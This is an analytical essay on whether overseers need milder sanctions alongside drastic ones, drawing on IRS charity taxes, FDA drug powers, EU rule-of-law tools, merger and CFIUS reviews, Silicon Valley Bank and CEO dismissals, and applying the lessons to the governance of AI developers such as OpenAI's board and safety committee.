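American charities pay no income tax, and insiders such as directors may not use a charity's money to enrich themselves. If they do, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke the charity's exemption, however small the amount. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) notes that in 1993 the head of the IRS told Congress the agency needed another way to enforce the rule. Treasury officials had spent several years arguing for lesser penalties because revocation was so severe, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*.

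Revocation also punishes the wrong people. If a hospital overpays its director, revoking its tax exemption takes money from the hospital, and so from its patients, while the director can keep the pay.

In 1996 Congress created taxes, known as intermediate sanctions, on charity insiders. If a charity pays its director $200,000 more than the job is worth, the director owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $50,000, and has to undo the overpayment. A director who fails to do so in time owes a further 200%, or $400,000. A manager who knowingly approved the overpayment may owe 10%, up to $20,000.

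An AI overseer might want a penalty like this one, which grows with the size of the offense, rises sharply if the offender refuses to correct it, and doesn't fall on the charity's beneficiaries. An AI company's board could do something similar by withholding part of a manager's bonus when a team misses a safety deadline, without affecting customers. The tax is easier to calculate, though, because the offense has a dollar value, while the danger a manager created by skipping a test can't be measured as precisely.

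Congress expected the new taxes to displace the old penalty, revocation. The IRS manual section *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* quotes legislative history saying that the taxes would generally be the only sanction. In practice, the IRS would revoke an exemption only if the organization no longer operated as a charity. The displacement seen in the earlier example was therefore deliberate here, which makes sense if revocation was far out of proportion to most offenses.

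### How often the IRS used the new taxes

The best evidence that the IRS has used its lesser sanctions comes from a project on executive pay that it began in 2004. The agency sent letters to 1,223 organizations and examined 782, according to its *Report on Exempt Organizations Executive Compensation Compliance Project* (2007). Twenty-five examinations led it to propose more than $21 million in taxes on 40 people, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *IRS EO Executive Compensation Report*.

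Most of that money was unrelated to the 1996 reform. ThinkAdvisor's *Perqs Lead to Penalties* (2007) reports that more than $16 million of it concerned private foundations, which have faced separate taxes since 1969. Only about $4 million concerned public charities, the reform's main target.

The letters may have changed more behavior than the taxes did. More than 30% of the organizations that received one amended their tax returns, though that is a much smaller change than cutting an executive's pay. The IRS could have sent the letters without a new sanction, but recipients may have taken them more seriously because they knew a tax could follow.

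Outsiders can't easily extend this record to later years. The IRS publishes figures on the excise taxes that organizations report, but says that figures for individuals, who owe the 1996 tax, are not available. So nobody can tell from the published figures whether the tax has become routine or fallen out of use, let alone whether insiders now take less.

There are good recent figures on revocation. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), from the inspector general that audits the IRS, covers about 1.9 million exempt organizations:

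| Fiscal year | Revocations after an examination | Automatic revocations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 94 | 35,868 |
| 2022 | 53 | 57,922 |
| 2023 | 141 | 59,378 |
| 2024 | 87 | 66,267 |
| 2025 | 44 | 56,932 |

An organization automatically loses its exemption if it fails to file a required return or notice for three years in a row. The penalty is the same in both columns, but the revocations in one of them required an official to examine the organization and decide that it deserved to lose its exemption. Many of the organizations that lost theirs automatically had perhaps stopped operating, so those revocations may have harmed nobody. The contrast still supports Schelling's advice about binding oneself in advance, because a drastic sanction is much easier to impose when a clear rule triggers it. A charter could copy this for AI by automatically suspending a release if the developer has not delivered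 its test results by a certain date.

TIGTA links the fall since 2021 in revocations after an examination to a fall in examinations, which IRS managers attributed to limited resources, competing priorities and the demands of training. The low number of revocations therefore doesn't show that the remaining charities followed the rules. The division that oversees exempt organizations also completed 65% fewer of its lighter compliance checks in 2025 than in 2021, and about a third of its staff then left under programs to shrink the government. An overseer that loses staff tends to use both its mild and severe tools less.

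### Drug safety after Vioxx

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar gap in its powers over drugs already on sale. It could withdraw approval, which would take a drug away from the patients it helped, or try to persuade the manufacturer to take a lesser step. The gap became notorious through the case of Vioxx, Merck's painkiller. A large trial published in 2000 raised concerns about heart attacks, but the FDA and Merck negotiated over the label for more than a year, and the new warning did not appear until April 2002. Merck took the drug off the market in 2004.

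The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order safety studies and label changes after approval. When the FDA learns of a new risk, it notifies the manufacturer, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label shouldn't change. If the two sides can't agree after further talks, which normally last no more than 30 days, the agency can order the change. Fines for a continuing violation double every 30 days, within limits, up to a total of $10 million. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended this kind of rising penalty for firms that hold out.

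The FDA has used its new tools, and required studies have become a routine part of drug approval. Their effect on patient safety is harder to determine because other changes happened at the same time. The same law required the agency to build a system for spotting side effects in insurance and medical records, and gave it more money for safety work. The recent Vioxx scandal may also have made doctors and manufacturers more careful under any set of rules.

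### Accelerated approval and the condition nobody enforced

The FDA has a much longer record with conditional approval. Since 1992 it has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then complete a confirmatory trial testing whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, or the manufacturer doesn't pursue it diligently, the agency can withdraw the drug.

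For many years the FDA did not carry out this second threat. Congressional auditors found in 2009 that it had never used its faster withdrawal procedure against a manufacturer with an overdue trial, even when the trial had been outstanding for nearly 13 years. In 2010 the agency proposed withdrawing midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure that it had approved in 1996, because nobody had confirmed its benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and the FDA let the drug stay on the market.

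In a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated drug approvals. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. A late trial isn't always the manufacturer's fault, since patients have little reason to risk receiving a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. But approval also gives the manufacturer less reason to hurry, because it is already earning money from the drug and the trial might end those earnings.

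Withdrawal was slow even when a trial had clearly failed. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020 and issued the final decision in April 2023. Conditional approval had postponed the decision until the drug had users and revenue, which made withdrawal harder.

An AI company's safety committee would face the same problem if it approved a model on condition that the developer finish a safety test within three months of launch. If the developer missed the deadline, the committee would have to either ignore the breach or shut down a model that customers had by then built products on. Shutting it down would do more damage than refusing the launch would have.

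In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and required manufacturers to report their progress about every six months. Congress also made it an offense not to pursue the trial diligently, so the agency can now threaten a penalty other than withdrawal. The same law created a quicker withdrawal procedure.

The FDA has used both main powers. In February 2024 it withdrew the cancer drug Pepaxto under the new procedure, although this was an easy first case because the manufacturer had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021. The next month it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was the progress of patient enrollment in its confirmatory trials. This second case is more impressive because the FDA enforced a condition while the company was still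 waiting for approval and had the strongest reason to comply.

### The European Union's nuclear option

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets member states suspend some of another member's rights, including its vote, for a serious and persistent breach of values such as the rule of law. In 2012 José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, called it the "nuclear option" and asked for a measure between it and political persuasion.

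The EU has never suspended a member's rights under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. The Commission began the preliminary stage against Poland in 2017, over political control of its courts, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Neither case has led to a finding of a breach.

The voting rule was at least as great an obstacle as the sanction's severity, the problem Barroso's phrase implies. All the other member states have to agree that a serious breach exists, and Poland and Hungary had promised to protect each other. Similarly, if an AI company's trust needs a large majority to dismiss a director, adding milder sanctions that require the same majority will achieve little.

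An EU regulation that took effect in 2021 avoids this mistake by letting a qualified majority of governments suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. A qualified majority is usually 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. The tool is easier to use but narrower, because a government can damage its courts or its press without directly affecting EU money.

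Even then, the Commission waited until the EU's highest court had rejected challenges from Hungary and Poland in February 2022. In September it proposed suspending about €7.5 billion of Hungary's funds over corruption and public contracts. Hungary promised 17 reforms and carried out some of them, and in December EU governments suspended about €6.3 billion. Hungary thus received some credit for partial compliance, as one would hope with a graduated tool.

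Hungary created an anti-corruption authority and, in 2023, passed laws to strengthen the independence of its courts. The court reforms were a condition for other money, which the EU had withheld under separate rules, so not all of these changes can be attributed to the 2021 regulation. The Commission released about €10 billion of that money in December 2023, the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Hungary not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission, arguing that Hungary had not met the conditions.

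That dispute points to a danger for any overseer that needs something from the party it oversees. The Commission maintained that the reforms justified the payment, but the timing gave other governments reason to suspect that a veto threat could also get money released. An AI company's directors could face similar pressure if they needed the chief executive to close a major investment while deciding whether he had met a safety condition.

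The suspension itself stayed in place. After two years, Hungary had not made enough changes to get the money back, and at the end of 2024 it permanently lost about €1 billion when the deadline for using those funds passed. A government may accept a large loss to its country's budget if the reforms would weaken its hold on power.

Poland changed course more sharply, but the EU never used the 2021 regulation against it. The Commission withheld pandemic recovery money under other rules, and the EU's highest court imposed daily fines. The governing party then lost its majority in the October 2023 election. The new government promised to restore the independence of the courts. The Commission released the money in early 2024 and ended the Article 7 case that May, before Poland had passed most of the promised laws. The opposition had campaigned partly on a promise to unlock the funds, so withholding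 them may have helped change Poland's conduct by giving voters a reason to replace the government that had refused to comply.

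## Records of overseers who hold both drastic and lesser powers

The European Commission has long been able to either block a merger or attach conditions to it. The American government has long had the same choice when foreigners buy American companies. Both publish counts of the outcomes of the deals they reviewed.

### European mergers since 1990

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and wait for clearance before they complete it. The Commission can clear the merger in a short first phase, with or without conditions, or open an in-depth investigation, which it must complete before it can prohibit a merger. The conditions are commitments the companies offer, such as selling one of two competing factories.

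European Commission statistics cover 9,647 mergers notified between September 1990 and May 2025:

| Outcome | First phase | In-depth investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without conditions | 8,650 | 65 |
| Cleared with conditions | 361 | 151 |
| Withdrawn by the companies | 201 | 56 |
| Prohibited | – | 33 |

The Commission has cleared mergers with conditions more than fifteen times as often as it has prohibited them. Most notified mergers raised no concerns, and it cleared 5,325 of them under a simplified procedure. It prohibited 0.3% of all notified mergers, but 11% of the 304 it investigated in depth. The 11% is a better guide to its willingness to use the veto, because it had serious doubts about those mergers.

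The Commission has become less likely to prohibit the mergers it investigates in depth. By the end of 2001 it had opened 114 in-depth investigations and issued 18 prohibitions (16%). Since then it has opened 190 and issued 15 (8%). The share of these mergers cleared with conditions rose only from 48% to 51%, less than would be expected if conditions had displaced prohibitions. The share cleared unconditionally rose from 18% to 24%.

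Defeats in court may be part of the reason. In 2002 judges annulled three of the Commission's prohibitions, and it issued none that year or the next. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that a legal defeat could damage a regulator in this way. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the Commission lost another case in 2024, when the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction over Illumina's purchase of GRAIL, which it had prohibited in 2022.

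Conditions have also become rarer. MLex's *EU Commission cleared 370 corporate deals in 2025* (2026) reports that the European Commission cleared 370 deals that year and imposed conditions in nine. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* notes that it prohibited none. An overseer with a full set of tools may still use them rarely, either because most deals are harmless or because it has become more lenient, and these counts don't show which.

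### Why withdrawals matter

Companies withdrew 56 mergers during in-depth investigations, more than the Commission prohibited. Some probably withdrew because they learned that they were likely to lose, so the veto stopped their deals without the Commission having to use it. Other withdrawals may have had nothing to do with the Commission, because a buyer's financing can collapse during an investigation.

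A table on Kris Yotam's wiki lists 12 mergers that companies abandoned during review between December 2019 and October 2024, five of them after the Commission had sent the companies its formal objections. The Commission prohibited three mergers in the same period. If the veto caused only those five withdrawals, it stopped eight mergers in total.

The threat of a prohibition also gives companies a reason to offer commitments. According to the European Commission, Paramount had to offer commitments in 2026 before the Commission would clear its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Without that threat, a company would presumably offer much less. The 512 conditional clearances therefore don't show that an overseer can manage without a veto. If OpenAI's safety committee gave up its power to halt a release in exchange for the right to negotiate conditions, the company might no longer have much reason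 to negotiate.

No official count includes the mergers that companies never proposed because their lawyers thought them hopeless, so the figures understate the veto's influence.

### Foreign investment in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can clear a deal outright or after the companies sign a mitigation agreement, but only the president can prohibit a deal. Mitigation agreements commit the companies to security measures, such as keeping certain data and equipment in the United States or giving the government a say in who serves as the company's security officer.

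According to CFIUS, companies filed 2,263 notices of deals within its powers from 2016 to 2025. Presidents issued nine decisions, or one for every 251 notices. Companies withdrew 555 notices, nearly a quarter of the total.

Not all 555 were deals that the veto stopped. In 2025 companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. In most cases the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Withdrawing and refiling restarts the legal time limit on the review, so it is in effect a delay that both sides have agreed to. The practice rose from 18% of notices in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to Clifford Chance (2026).

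The companies abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the remaining seven, either the committee could find no conditions that would make the deal safe or the companies rejected the conditions it proposed. There were also two presidential decisions on deals notified that year. If we count only those two, the government stopped about 1% of notified deals. But at least 37 of the year's 207 notices were refilings, so there were at most 170 separate deals. Security objections ended nine of them, or more than 5%.

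Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) adds that both presidential decisions concerned deals that had already closed, so the buyers had to sell what they had bought. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but one might exist because a buyer that hasn't completed a purchase can drop it quietly, whereas one that already owns the business has more to lose by giving in. An AI overseer that reviews models before release gives managers the same chance to back down privately.

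CFIUS's milder tools have not recently replaced its severe ones. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that the share of notices with mitigation measures held steady at 12% in 2025, while abandonments rose.

A presidential prohibition isn't always final. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump then ordered a new review, and the deal went ahead in June under a mitigation agreement. The prohibition may have helped the government get better terms, or the outcome may reflect the change of president.

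### The work that conditions create

A regulator that prohibits a deal is usually finished with it, but one that imposes conditions has years of work ahead. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, so even if no company had more than one, they inspected fewer than one in five. In 2024 they made 79 visits and imposed five civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. Inspectors can also use other checks, such as outside auditors and regular reports, but those depend more on what the companies choose to disclose.

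The burden of checking agreements grows unless the overseer closes old ones, as CFIUS did with 23 in 2025. A body as small as OpenAI's safety committee would need staff or outside auditors to do most of the checking. Conditions that end automatically would help limit the number in force.

Regulators also need to be able to penalize companies that give them false information, since conditions based on it may address the wrong problem. The European Commission recently fined Kingspan, a building-materials company, €40 million for misleading it during a 2021 merger review, even though Kingspan had abandoned the deal. A comparable rule for AI would punish a developer that hid test results, even if it later decided not to release the model.

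### Whether merger conditions achieved their aim

Competition authorities have later checked whether the conditions they placed on mergers worked. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of these, staff interviewed nearly 200 businesses and collected sales data, according to the FTC's *Looking Back Again* (2017). They counted a condition as a success if it had maintained or restored competition.

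The FTC (2017) found that every sale of a complete, working business under its merger orders succeeded. Most sales of selected assets, such as a few shops or product lines, also worked, but less reliably. Around 20% of the 50 orders failed, according to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies*. The law firm also points to two later failures outside the study, the Hertz and Albertsons orders, where the buyers of the assets went bankrupt within a year.

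How the companies carried out a sale mattered too. Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer note that 78% of orders were likely to succeed when the buyer had no complaints about the process, compared with 56% when the buyer had complaints. These included having too little time to inspect what they were buying. A required fix for an AI model could fail for similar reasons, for instance if outside testers had only a few days with the repaired version.

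An earlier European study had less favorable results. It examined 96 conditions from 40 mergers and judged 57% of them effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective, according to *Merger Control*. The two studies used different standards, so the difference in results doesn't show that the Americans designed better conditions. Both authorities were also evaluating their own work.

*EU Merger Remedies* offers a more independent judgment, using share prices to infer what investors expected of the Commission's decisions. It concludes that the Commission did not always impose conditions appropriately. Investors seemed able to predict whether conditions would work if the companies had agreed to them in the first phase of review, but not if they came out of an in-depth investigation. The study suggests that this may be a measurement problem or may reflect the greater bargaining power that merging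 companies have later in the process. If bargaining power is the explanation, an AI overseer would have another reason to state its conditions early.

Compliance with a condition doesn't guarantee that it works. In 2025 the Commission published a study of its orders against companies that broke competition law, which are separate from merger conditions. Companies had fully carried out most of the orders, but fewer than half were effective, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025).

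The type of condition also limits how far merger results apply to AI. The FTC's best results came from structural conditions, such as selling a business, which need little monitoring once the sale is complete. Duso, Bernhardt and Piechucka find that the Commission uses structural conditions more often than behavioral ones, which are promises about future conduct, although behavioral conditions are becoming more common. AI overseers will rarely be able to use structural conditions because a developer can't sell off a model's dangerous abilities. The developer would mostly have to make promises about how it tests, monitors and restricts the model.

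These success rates are also not evidence that the Commission should have attached conditions to the mergers it prohibited. Authorities accept conditions when they believe the problem can be fixed, so the studies cover the more promising cases. A merger between the only two makers of a product may have no workable remedy.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors have more graduated tools than almost any other regulator. They can order a bank to correct a fault, lower its confidential rating, negotiate an informal agreement, issue a formal order or restrict the bank's growth. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had all of these tools when they oversaw Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023.

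The next month, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. He mainly blamed the bank, whose managers had failed to handle the basic risks of rising interest rates and depositor withdrawals. But he also wrote that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action."

Supervisors had found many of the faults. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make the bank improve its risk management, without delivering it. In effect, they kept using the mildest tools long after it was clear that the bank wasn't responding to them.

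A long list of mild tools can give an overseer a reason to put off stronger action. After issuing a finding, a bank supervisor can truthfully say that she has dealt with the problem, and the bank can say that it is working on a plan. Both then have a reason to wait, even if the danger is growing. If the supervisor could only close the bank or leave it alone, she would at least know when she had failed to act.

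The review does not establish that this is what happened. It gives other reasons for the slow response, including that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew larger and more complex. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* also quotes Barr's conclusion that a shift in supervisory policy had "impeded effective supervision." Barr took office in July 2022, so he was partly judging decisions made under his predecessor.

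Another problem with treating the collapse as evidence against lesser tools is that these tools made matters worse only if supervisors would otherwise have taken stronger action in time. Nothing in the review suggests that they would have. Supervisors were unlikely to close a profitable, fast-growing bank in 2021 because of weak risk management. Without lesser tools, they would probably have done nothing, and the bank would have failed anyway.

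Escalation needs a deadline, like the one in the nursing home rules. For example, a charter could bar an AI developer with three overdue safety fixes from releasing another model until it completes them.

### Why boards rarely dismiss chief executives

A company's board also has milder options than dismissal, such as cutting a chief executive's bonus or making someone else chair of the board. American boards force out only about 3% of chief executives a year. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, tried to measure how costly dismissal would have to be to explain such a low rate.

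In Taylor's model, a board doesn't know how able its chief executive is, so it starts with a guess and revises it as it sees the company's profits. It can dismiss him and hire a successor, whose ability is also uncertain. The board does this only when it expects the gain from a successor to exceed the cost of dismissal, so a higher cost makes it wait longer. Taylor could therefore infer the cost from how rarely boards dismiss chief executives and how badly companies perform beforehand.

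As an invented example, suppose that 12 out of 100 boards expect to gain from a new chief executive, and that three of those 12 expect to gain more than $200 million. If only those three dismiss their chief executives, boards are acting as if a dismissal costs about $200 million.

Taylor estimates that, to match the observed dismissal rate, the average board in his model must behave as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Most of this perceived cost reflects entrenchment, meaning that directors protect the chief executive for reasons of their own, such as friendship, and is not a real cost to shareholders. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gives averages of about $300 million per dismissal for direct costs such as severance pay and $1 billion for entrenchment. Those figures are much larger than Taylor's minimum, but entrenchment again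 accounts for most of the total. Taylor's model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3% without the perceived cost.

This is some of the best evidence that private losses make overseers too reluctant to use a drastic power. Based on the average figures for dismissals, private losses make up more than three-quarters of the total, an even larger share than in the earlier safety committee example.

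Taylor's study is weaker evidence for graduated tools. The boards in it could already cut a chief executive's pay, and the model doesn't show whether they did so instead of firing him. A director who won't fire a friend may not want to cut his bonus either. If friendship is the obstacle, replacing some of the directors might help more than giving the same directors another tool.

The estimate also depends on what the model leaves out. Taylor inferred entrenchment from behavior that his model couldn't explain as a real cost to the company, without observing friendship or fear. If good successors are harder to find than he assumed, for example, a board might reasonably keep a mediocre chief executive, and the estimate would wrongly count its caution as entrenchment.

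Dismissal may be less rare than the 3% suggests. Researchers usually identify dismissals from press reports and the chief executive's age, but many boards let a failing chief executive resign, citing personal reasons. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen instead estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. Their estimate was between 38% and 55% of all departures, far more than researchers had classed as dismissals. These resignations resemble the mergers that companies withdraw before the Commission can prohibit them. If boards often remove chief executives this way, they are less reluctant to do so than Taylor's model implies, and the true cost of dismissal is lower.

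Making it easier to dismiss a chief executive might not always help. In the model presented in *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014), weak shareholder control lets boards keep bad chief executives, but it also protects boards from biased or badly informed shareholders who want to dismiss a good one. Whether more pressure improves the board's decisions depends on which effect is larger. Directors of AI companies also face pressure from employees and investors, as OpenAI's board did after dismissing its chief executive, so a reform that makes directors easier to influence could help whichever group applies the most pressure.

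### Direct tests of responsive regulation

None of these records directly tests whether escalating through the enforcement pyramid makes firms behave better. The Commission negotiates over a single merger, and a board may dismiss only one chief executive in a decade.

Braithwaite cites a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence that responsive regulation works. The review pooled many earlier studies and found the most consistent deterrent effects where regulators combined several kinds of intervention. This finding fits the pyramid, but it would also fit a regulator that inspected, educated and fined firms all at once, so it doesn't show that using the tools in order of severity helps.

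Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker came closer to testing the theory in a 2009 study that surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition regulator. They found limited support for responsive regulation. The survey answers may be unreliable, because firms that resent a regulator may describe its conduct unfairly and exaggerate how well they obey the law.

Even with accurate answers, it would be hard to tell whether escalation works, because regulators don't choose whom to punish at random. They save severe sanctions for firms that have already ignored milder ones. Those firms will probably keep breaking the law more than others do, even if the sanctions improve their behavior, so a simple comparison could make an effective penalty look useless or harmful. It could also make warning letters look more effective than they are, because firms that comply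 after receiving one may have been planning to comply anyway.

Researchers could avoid both errors by randomly assigning similar firms to different sequences of sanctions, much as the Hawaii trial assigned people on probation. There are too few leading AI developers to run such a trial on the firms themselves, but an overseer could still vary how it treats minor faults. For instance, it could randomly choose which late safety reports get a reminder and which lead to an immediate public notice, then compare how quickly the developer delivers the reports in each group.

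## Case reports from AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Overseers of AI developers have made too few major decisions in public for statistical analysis, let alone an experiment. Four episodes, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, can be examined from public information. The record of each has gaps, partly because many of the people involved owe their companies confidentiality, and some have had to testify in court.

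### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. The nonprofit board controlled the business, so the four needed nobody else's consent.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four, has spoken at length about their reasons. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board 'Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch'* quotes a 2024 podcast in which she said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated the point about ChatGPT in May 2026, in testimony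 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Altman testified at the same trial that he had not been trying to deceive the board, California Insider reported.

Toner also said that Altman could always explain away any single incident, according to NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired*. In October 2023, two executives brought the directors screenshots and other documents and said they did not believe Altman would change. The board fired him the next month.

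OpenAI's board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reports that more than 90% of employees demanded that Altman return and the directors resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and work on a competing venture under Altman and Brockman, who had resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive the board had just appointed, joined them, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who as a director had reportedly helped remove Altman a few days earlier.

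Altman returned in less than a week. According to California Insider, his conditions included removing the old board and having Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, approve the new one.

The employees also stood to lose money, because the firing derailed a plan by investors led by the venture fund Thrive Capital to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Three of the four directors lost their seats, and Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

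The board did use its power of dismissal, although people often cite this episode as proof that the power is too damaging to use. When an interviewer asked Toner in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She was speaking three years later and only for herself. Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing* noted that in her first interview after the firing she had declined to say whether she would have done anything differently. Sutskever had changed sides within days. If Toner's later account is right, fear of the consequences did not stop the board from acting, but the board then had trouble upholding its decision.

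### Was the firing too drastic or badly prepared?

Very few chief executives return the week after an American board forces them out. Forcing out a chief executive is therefore not inherently self-defeating, and something about this dismissal must have been unusual.

OpenAI's board prepared poorly for firing Altman. It chose an interim chief executive who turned against it, which suggests that nobody had confirmed her support. It had held the two executives' documents for about a month, yet it gave employees little reason to believe Altman had done anything serious. Experts on corporate governance told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI's approach was a mess, whether or not the directors were right to fire him.

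One widely read rumor held that the board had acted after receiving a letter about a research breakthrough called Q\*. In 2025 Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that this was "totally false," and that she hadn't corrected it earlier because she owed the company confidentiality about its research. She said that former directors still have such duties, and that lawyers in later court cases might compare her statements for small discrepancies.

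Those duties explain a former director's silence better than the board's, because in November 2023 the directors controlled the company and could presumably have decided to publish more. They may have held back to protect the executives who had confided in them, or to avoid being sued. A public report would have helped them more that week than any other lesser tool, and they would have had to write it before the vote.

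There is also evidence that the firing would have met fierce resistance however well the board explained it. Employees were about to lose a chance to sell their shares, and they had the option of working elsewhere.

Toner and Altman, who both have a stake in the dispute, disagree about why employees backed him. Toner says they heard that the only alternative was the destruction of the company. Altman, in an interview covered by Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), credited their shared commitment to the company's mission. If Toner is right, a board with a convincing successor and a plan for the share sale might have kept many of them, whereas if Altman is right, the board would first have had to persuade people that he was a danger to the mission. Better preparation might have helped in either case.

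The most likely explanation is that the decision was severe enough to give many people a reason to fight it, and they won within days because it was poorly prepared. Better preparation alone might have been enough for the decision to stand, but this can't be tested.

### What milder steps the board could have taken

A typical board can punish a chief executive by cutting his stock award. OpenAI's directors didn't have this option because Altman held no shares. He told the same interviewer that holding none had been a mistake because it confused people about his motives.

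The directors could have ordered Altman to tell them about every major launch in advance, and they could easily have caught a breach because launches are public. An order to fix the safety processes would have worked badly, because the directors relied on Altman's own descriptions of those processes and had no other way to check whether he had complied.

An outside investigation would have dealt with that problem, but OpenAI commissioned one only after the board had fired Altman. According to Silicon UK, Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, said the investigation found that the firing was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. He also said that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. If the investigation had come first, with Altman on leave, the directors would have had either an independent finding to show the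 staff or a reason to reconsider.

Toner's reply is that the board had to surprise Altman because he would otherwise have done everything in his power to stop it from reaching a vote. Inc. reports that he had already sought support for removing her from the board over a research paper, which is some evidence for her claim. Graduated tools depend on an overseer being able to start with a small step and still have its larger powers when it needs them. This isn't possible if the chief executive can treat the first step as a warning and replace the overseer.

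But secrecy also made it impossible to prepare the staff. A board in this position needs protection from removal while it investigates, so that it can take its time. Without that protection, five more tools would not have helped much.

The review's finding limits how far the case applies to AI safety. The directors didn't fire Altman to stop a particular model, and blocking a model probably wouldn't have disrupted the employees' share sale.

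### The safety committee that asks for delays

Of the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. He later joined the company's Safety and Security Committee. He had seen firsthand what happens when an overseer acts without support, which might make him slower to use a drastic power, or just more careful about preparing for it.

The committee's first known actions were only review and advice, with no sign of a dispute. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that the committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's security measures and safeguards, and that the company said it would adopt the committee's recommendations in five areas. The committee also saw the safety test results for o1-preview, an early model built to reason through problems, before OpenAI released it.

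In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, but said its members could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." OpenAI's announcement had given the committee a stronger power, the authority to delay a release. Managers could refuse a request, at least in theory, and the word "request" may reflect how the members saw their role.

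At the time, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments might be a big deal or just words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which. He was cautiously optimistic, especially if the committee could hire staff.

Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for delay is still the best evidence of how the committee has used its powers. It shows that the committee has tried to slow a release. It also fits what advocates of graduated tools would predict, since members who could have halted a release apparently asked for more time instead. But the number of requests is hard to interpret without a count of the models reviewed, and the testimony doesn't show how OpenAI responded.

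Confidentiality may be one reason the members were willing to ask. A private request can't set off an employee revolt or a newspaper story, and it lets managers agree without looking as if they have lost. But managers can also refuse without anyone outside noticing, so they could easily ignore a committee that made only private requests.

In October 2026, employees tried to get OpenAI's overseers to act. The company had just fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They posted a letter addressed to the company's directors and safety committees, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which relayed a CNBC report. They asked the company to suspend work on models whose behavior would be harder for humans to monitor. The committee could have taken up this request for a conditional delay.

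OpenAI answered the letter publicly, saying it agreed with the principle of keeping advanced models open to monitoring and would continue investing in it. It did not announce a suspension, and there is no public sign that the committee made a decision about the letter.

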